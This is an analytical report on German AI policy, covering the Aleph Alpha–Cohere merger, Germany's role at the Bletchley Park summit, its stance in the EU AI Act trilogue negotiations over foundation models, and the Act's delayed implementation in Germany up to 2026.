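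On 24 April 2026 Aleph Alpha and the larger Canadian developer Cohere announced that they would merge. The Schwarz Group promised 500 million euros for Cohere's next funding round, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* valued the combined company at about 20 billion dollars and reported that the German government, by then led by Friedrich Merz, wanted to be an anchor customer. Aleph Alpha still released a new language model for public authorities and industry, Kolibri, in autumn 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). By the end of October, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* described the merger as in effect a takeover by Cohere, with Heidelberg remaining a research site.

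Habeck's remark was about European companies, and by that standard this was a disappointing result. It looks better under the government's wider definition of sovereignty, because Cohere has a second headquarters in Berlin, has a German lead investor and comes from a country that Germany regards as a close partner.

### Germany at the Bletchley Park summit

The British government called the summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss "frontier AI", the most capable models, and the especially severe risks they might pose. Wissing attended on the first day with a delegation of four, himself included. On the second day, Habeck stood in for Chancellor Scholz among the heads of government with a delegation of twelve, and the official Benjamin Brake took Wissing's place among the digital ministers. Wissing spoke to Nick Clegg of Meta about the G7 process and EU law, and to OpenAI's chief executive,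 Sam Altman, about international rules for AI. They agreed on no joint measures. These details come from the German government's *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*, its January 2024 reply to the far-right party AfD.

There is little record of what either minister said at the summit about severe risks. When the AfD asked which positions the German representatives had taken, the government answered only that it stressed the opportunities of AI and supported international rules to minimise or exclude risks. It had not negotiated the summit's declaration directly with countries such as China, because the EU did so for its members.

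Habeck had raised the question of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change. His department head Daniela Brönstrup, who was with him, reported at the committee session of 15 November that he saw it as double-edged, because openness could also give attackers a way in. The scientists present disagreed sharply about it. Habeck's point about attackers is the most specific remark about the dangers of advanced AI that the minutes attribute to either minister.

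Both ministries had worked to shift attention away from risk. Brake said his side had pushed before the summit for more discussion of opportunities, and the digital ministers held a session on them. Habeck pressed for the leaders' summary to mention opportunities at the start. An SPD member asked whether the summit had neglected present harms in favour of distant ones. Anna Christmann, the Green start-up commissioner in Habeck's ministry, replied that the focus on frontier AI was important but that governments also had to watch the effects of current models.

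However, the AfD wrote, citing the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, that Germany had called for mandatory safety tests and had apparently failed to get them. The government neither confirmed nor denied this. Two weeks after the summit, Christmann told the committee that Germany still opposed requiring outside bodies to test high-risk systems before they go on sale. The two positions are compatible if developers do the mandatory tests themselves, but without a German text from the summit, it is unclear what the government had asked for.

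Britain and the United States used the occasion to announce AI safety institutes, state bodies that develop tests for advanced models. Kluckert told the committee that Germany planned no such institute, and in January the government cited the AI Act as its own approach. Later in 2024 Germany nevertheless joined the Seoul Declaration, which supports such institutes. By June 2026 the Merz government was planning one, according to Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut auf Weltklasseniveau* (2026). Bitkom complained that the government still did not know in enough detail what the most advanced models could do.

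### Where the Green and the Free Democrat differed

Wissing and Habeck agreed on the main questions. Both put opportunities before risks, worried about dependence on foreign suppliers and wanted the law to regulate uses of AI. Mordhorst remarked in committee on how united the government was, and the minutes contain little that contradicts him.

They differed more over binding rules. Christmann told the committee that companies needed legal certainty and that the priority was to finish the AI Act. She also wanted transparency rules for the development of foundation models, and saw common ground with the European Parliament on this. Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary under Habeck, defended the joint paper with France and Italy as a balance between opportunities and risks, while Wissing was pleased that the paper limited only the use of AI. He raised objections to the finished AI Act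 before Germany approved it.

Christmann was speaking for the whole government in November 2023, so her answers are limited evidence of what the Greens wanted. She spoke more freely in a 2025 keynote at a digital health fair, after the FDP had left the coalition. According to DMEA's *Why Europe should stick to its AI Act*, she advised against reopening the law because a new debate would create years of legal uncertainty. She argued that reliable rules could make trustworthy AI a European mark of quality. Wissing hoped for the same commercial advantage from "AI made in Germany", but expected it to come from a voluntary standard.

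## Germany's positions in the final AI Act negotiations

Germany voted for the Council's general approach on 6 December 2022 but attached a statement to the minutes. In the three-sentence *Statement by Germany* (Council of the European Union, 2022), the government supported the text, saw "some need for improvements on certain aspects" and asked for these to be considered in the talks with Parliament. It did not name the aspects but referred to written comments it had sent on 8 November.

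In January 2023, the civil rights organisation Digitalcourage published a more specific German position paper. According to *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* (2023), Germany did not want the police to use real-time facial recognition but wanted investigators to be able to search existing images. It also wanted EU law to rule out AI lie detectors, automated scoring of debtors and software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act, biometrics use* reported that Germany was closer than other member states to Parliament's negotiators on biometrics and predictive policing.

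### The August 2023 answer

Digitalcourage objected that biometric searches of images after the event broke the coalition agreement, which had promised that European law would exclude biometric recognition in public spaces. The Left party raised the same objection in parliament. The government's reply, *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung* (2023), which Habeck's ministry sent on 25 August, denied any breach. The government argued that the agreement rejected biometric recording "for surveillance purposes", and that it only wanted EU law to leave open the possibility of identification after the event, for instance when investigators evaluate evidence. The police would still need a legal basis that complied with the German constitution.

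The government relied on a different phrase from the one its critics quoted. The critics' phrase, the promise about public spaces, is not limited to surveillance purposes and deals specifically with what European law should exclude. The critics therefore had the better case on the wording, although the coalition parties may have been thinking mainly of live cameras.

Two months into the trilogue, the German government told the Left party that it would not be appropriate to class all generative AI systems as high-risk, because people use them in very different fields. It did not regard foundation models as high-risk either, since they have no specific purpose that could put them on the law's list of high-risk uses. The government was still examining which duties would suit generative systems, and the ministries were still discussing whether developers should disclose copyrighted training data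 and how the law should treat emotion recognition.

### From Rome to the breakdown of 10 November

The negotiators seemed to find a solution at the trilogue of 24 October. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes how Parliament gave up its demand that every foundation model face the same duties and accepted a two-tier approach. On 5 November, the Spanish presidency of the Council presented a draft that would have required all developers to document what their models could and could not do and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. These stricter duties would mainly have affected companies from outside Europe.

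Habeck had meanwhile met his French and Italian colleagues, Bruno Le Maire and Adolfo Urso, and industry representatives in Rome on 30 October. In the joint communiqué, which the Italian Embassy in Paris published in *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, Habeck said the three agreed on the need for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". Rules should apply "where specific risks arise in application". The ministers also wanted less bureaucracy and supported a European consortium to develop language technologies and foundation models. They did not publicly reject the two-tier approach, but Habeck's state secretary Franziska Brantner later traced the three countries' joint position to this meeting.

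Member states raised their objections in the Council on Thursday 9 November, and the talks broke down on Friday 10 November, though accounts differ on the date of the breakdown. Kohn and van Neerven place both the objections and the early departure of Parliament's representatives on 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party, but Parliament has no seat in that group. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on Monday 13 November that Parliament's side had walked out of a technical trilogue the previous Friday. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, gave the same day in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

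Germany, France and Italy could stop the talks without taking part in them, because in a trilogue the presidency negotiates for all the governments, on a mandate they have agreed beforehand. With the EU's three most populous countries opposed, Spain, which held the presidency, had no clear mandate on foundation models, and Parliament had nobody to negotiate with. Zenner said that when he left the room he put the law's chances of passing at 10 per cent at most.

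### What the non-paper proposed

On 18 November the three governments circulated a non-paper, an informal position document. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU later asked which German ministry had written it. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry replied that the whole government had written it, according to the *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of the Bundestag digital committee's meeting on 13 December.

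In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, the governments of Italy, France and Germany held that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology". They accepted binding rules for general-purpose AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. For the foundation models that power these products, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow G7 principles.

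The mandatory part was the model card, which developers would have to publish for every foundation model to explain how it works, what it can do and where its limits lie. The governments listed examples of what a card might contain: the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, studies of bias and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The details would follow best practice among developers, so the companies would largely decide how much to disclose.

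An AI governance body could draw up guidelines and check model cards. Companies could report breaches of the code to this body, which would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions during an initial observation period of unspecified length. After that, the governments would consider sanctions only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules without correcting the breaches, and only after an impact assessment.

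The three governments rejected the two-tier approach in one sentence and gave no reason. Bitkom, which supported their proposal, argued that a model's size does not measure its risk. That is a fair objection to a crude threshold, but it does not show that the most capable models need no additional checks. The rejection is also odd as industrial policy, because the upper tier would mostly have covered European companies' American competitors. Perhaps the governments expected their own developers to reach that tier soon.

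### Risks in the model itself

Bitkom also argued that a model's developer cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of every application that others build on it. This is true of a recruitment tool that a customer develops years later, but the argument is less convincing for faults already in the model when the customer buys it.

In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis criticised the joint paper on these grounds, stressing how much depends on foundation models once others build on them. If a model is biased or gives dangerous instructions, many products built on it can have the same fault. Rules for applications would then make thousands of companies responsible for a fault that only the model's developer could fix.

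The German government partly accepted this. Brantner told the committee that smaller companies could be liable for high-risk products and therefore needed information about the models they used. The non-paper called for red-teaming and for protecting models against abuse, both of which developers can do before any application exists. So even the governments that put the premise forward did not fully hold to it. The premise is a reasonable argument for keeping most of the law's duties at the level of applications, but not for leaving models without enforceable duties.

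German business was divided. The DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the chambers of commerce and industry, opposed both overregulating the start of the value chain and releasing model developers from responsibility. It insisted that transparency duties apply to foundation models and that the G7 code not replace those duties. The KI Bundesverband, or German AI Association (2023), welcomed the search for a middle way between the joint paper and Parliament's position. The German data protection authorities sided with Parliament, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

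### How much influence did Aleph Alpha and Mistral have?

Many accounts attribute the governments' change of course to two start-ups, Aleph Alpha and the French developer Mistral. Kohn and van Neerven write that the three countries acted "under pressure from national AI companies", and Bareis also asserts this pressure. Neither account reproduces a letter, meeting record or draft that would show what the companies asked for and what the governments adopted.

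There is better evidence that the companies' interests mattered to the governments. IAPP reported that France and Germany themselves argued that the planned rules would hurt domestic developers such as Mistral. Industry representatives took part in the Rome meeting, although the communiqué does not name them. Habeck appeared with Aleph Alpha's chief executive a few days later.

Lobbying is a plausible explanation for the change, but not the only one. The government had already argued in August that foundation models lack a specific purpose, and Wissing and Stark-Watzinger had their own reasons for wanting light regulation. But the August answer contained no objection to binding duties for these models, and the firm rejection of two tiers came only in November. The draft of 5 November is also a plausible explanation, because it gave the ministries a detailed two-tier text to object to for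 the first time.

### The compromise of December 2023

On 19 November, a day after the joint non-paper, the Commission presented a compromise. It required model cards for all foundation models, which it renamed general-purpose AI models. Models with systemic risk, measured at first by computing power, would be subject to additional requirements. Codes of practice would explain how to comply. *EU AI Act update* (2023), from Technology's Legal Edge, describes the codes as a response to the non-paper. Since the two texts were only a day apart, the Commission probably knew what the three governments wanted before the non-paper circulated.

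A technical meeting on 27 November still made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The final trilogue began on 6 December and produced a provisional agreement on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of negotiation.

The agreement kept the two tiers. All developers of general-purpose models had transparency duties, and those whose models posed a systemic risk had stricter ones. The initial threshold for systemic risk was 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or calculations, used to train the model. Brantner had been told that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were above it. Parsa Marvi, an SPD member of the committee, pointed out that models were tending to get smaller and suggested user numbers as another measure. Brantner replied that the agreement allowed for other criteria and that the threshold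 could change without a new law.

Germany did better on most of its other demands. The law did not cover research and development, and it provided for regulatory sandboxes, which Germany had proposed. It banned emotion recognition at work. Germany had also wanted a complete ban on real-time facial recognition but found no majority for it in the Council. Meyer-Cabri said that France in particular had wanted the technology for the Olympic Games. The agreement banned it in principle but allowed it for serious crimes with a judge's approval. As far as Meyer-Cabri had heard, a judge would also have to approve searches of recorded images, and member states could adopt stricter rules.

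Brantner told the committee that the joint non-paper had made "a very noticeable difference". She said Germany had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the law, but had wanted the smaller ones to be covered by codes of practice, which European standards could later replace. She called this "exactly the proposal that we made". Her account matches the outcome of the negotiations more closely than it matches the non-paper, which described standards only as a possible "important tool" and did not distinguish between smaller and larger models.

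Brandl thought most of the paper had not made it into the agreement. Meyer-Cabri pointed out that the rules for models were lighter than Parliament had originally wanted, but Parliament had already moved to two tiers in October, before the paper existed. Compared with the Spanish draft, the three governments mainly gained a larger role for codes of practice and, later, standards.

### Wissing's objection and the German yes

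Volker Wissing appeared before the same committee that afternoon and was much less satisfied than Brantner. An AfD member recalled him saying before the final trilogue that letting the AI Act fail would be less dramatic than getting it wrong. Wissing now declined to judge the agreement until he had the written text. He feared that rules for the technology itself would soon be outdated and that developers would then leave Europe. Brandl said he was sympathetic to Wissing's position but saw no sign that it had influenced the negotiations. Wissing disagreed and mentioned his work on the G7 code, which he said he had personally proposed, partly to prepare for the AI Act talks.

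The FDP was still pressing for lighter requirements in January 2024, which was awkward because its justice minister, Marco Buschmann, shared the lead on the law. France was also reluctant, and Italy and Austria had concerns. Together with Germany, these three countries could have blocked the law.

On 30 January Wissing withdrew his objection. Mangin's *Artificial intelligence* reports him as saying that the dispute over Germany's position had ended with "an acceptable compromise". He added that the agreement laid the foundations for trustworthy AI and that he had achieved improvements for small and medium-sized companies. The economy and justice ministries announced that Germany would vote yes. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) commented that Wissing had wanted a different law but had failed to get it.

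It is not clear which improvements Wissing meant. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* cites a source who said there had been few late changes to the text. France could at least point to specific concessions: a regular review of the threshold for systemic risk and a mention of business secrets in a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law. Germany's decision left France without its most important partner for blocking the act, and France gave up its resistance too.

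Coreper approved the AI Act unanimously on 2 February 2024. Habeck said that the law would let Europe use the potential of AI "without losing sight of the risks" and that "this balancing act has succeeded". The BMWK (2024) attributed the limited duties for general-purpose models partly to the German government's efforts.

The Act contains more of the non-paper's instruments than of its principles:

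| Demand in the non-paper | Final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Regulate applications, not the models themselves | No: separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Model cards | Yes, in substance: developers must document their models |
| Self-regulation through codes of conduct | Partly: codes of practice explain how to meet legal duties |
| An AI governance body | Yes, with more power: the European AI Office |
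| No sanctions at first | Largely no: the Act provides for fines |
| No two-tier approach | No: stricter duties for models with systemic risk |
| A role for European standards | Yes: they are to replace the codes of practice |

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, a year after their duties began. The three governments therefore got a short period without fines, but it ended on a fixed date, whether or not repeated breaches had been proven. The Digital Services Coordinator's *AI standardisation* explains that harmonised standards benefit companies because a system that conforms to one counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers.

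### Implementation in Germany

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each country must name the authorities that supervise it. Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the digital committee, warned in December 2023 that this would be difficult in Germany, where about 200 offices dealt with product safety. Armand Zorn of the SPD urged the government to decide quickly. Brantner agreed but could not yet say which authority would take the lead.

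The coalition fell eleven months later without passing an implementing law. Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities, three months after Friedrich Merz's government took office. His government sent its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, in February 2026 and to the Bundestag in March.

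The DIHK (2026) complained in April about the missed deadline and called it essential to pass the law quickly. It added that the standards and guidelines companies needed to comply were late or had not appeared. This was a particular problem for the approach Germany had argued for, which left much of the detail to standards. The Bundestag did not vote on the bill until June 2026, ten months after the deadline.
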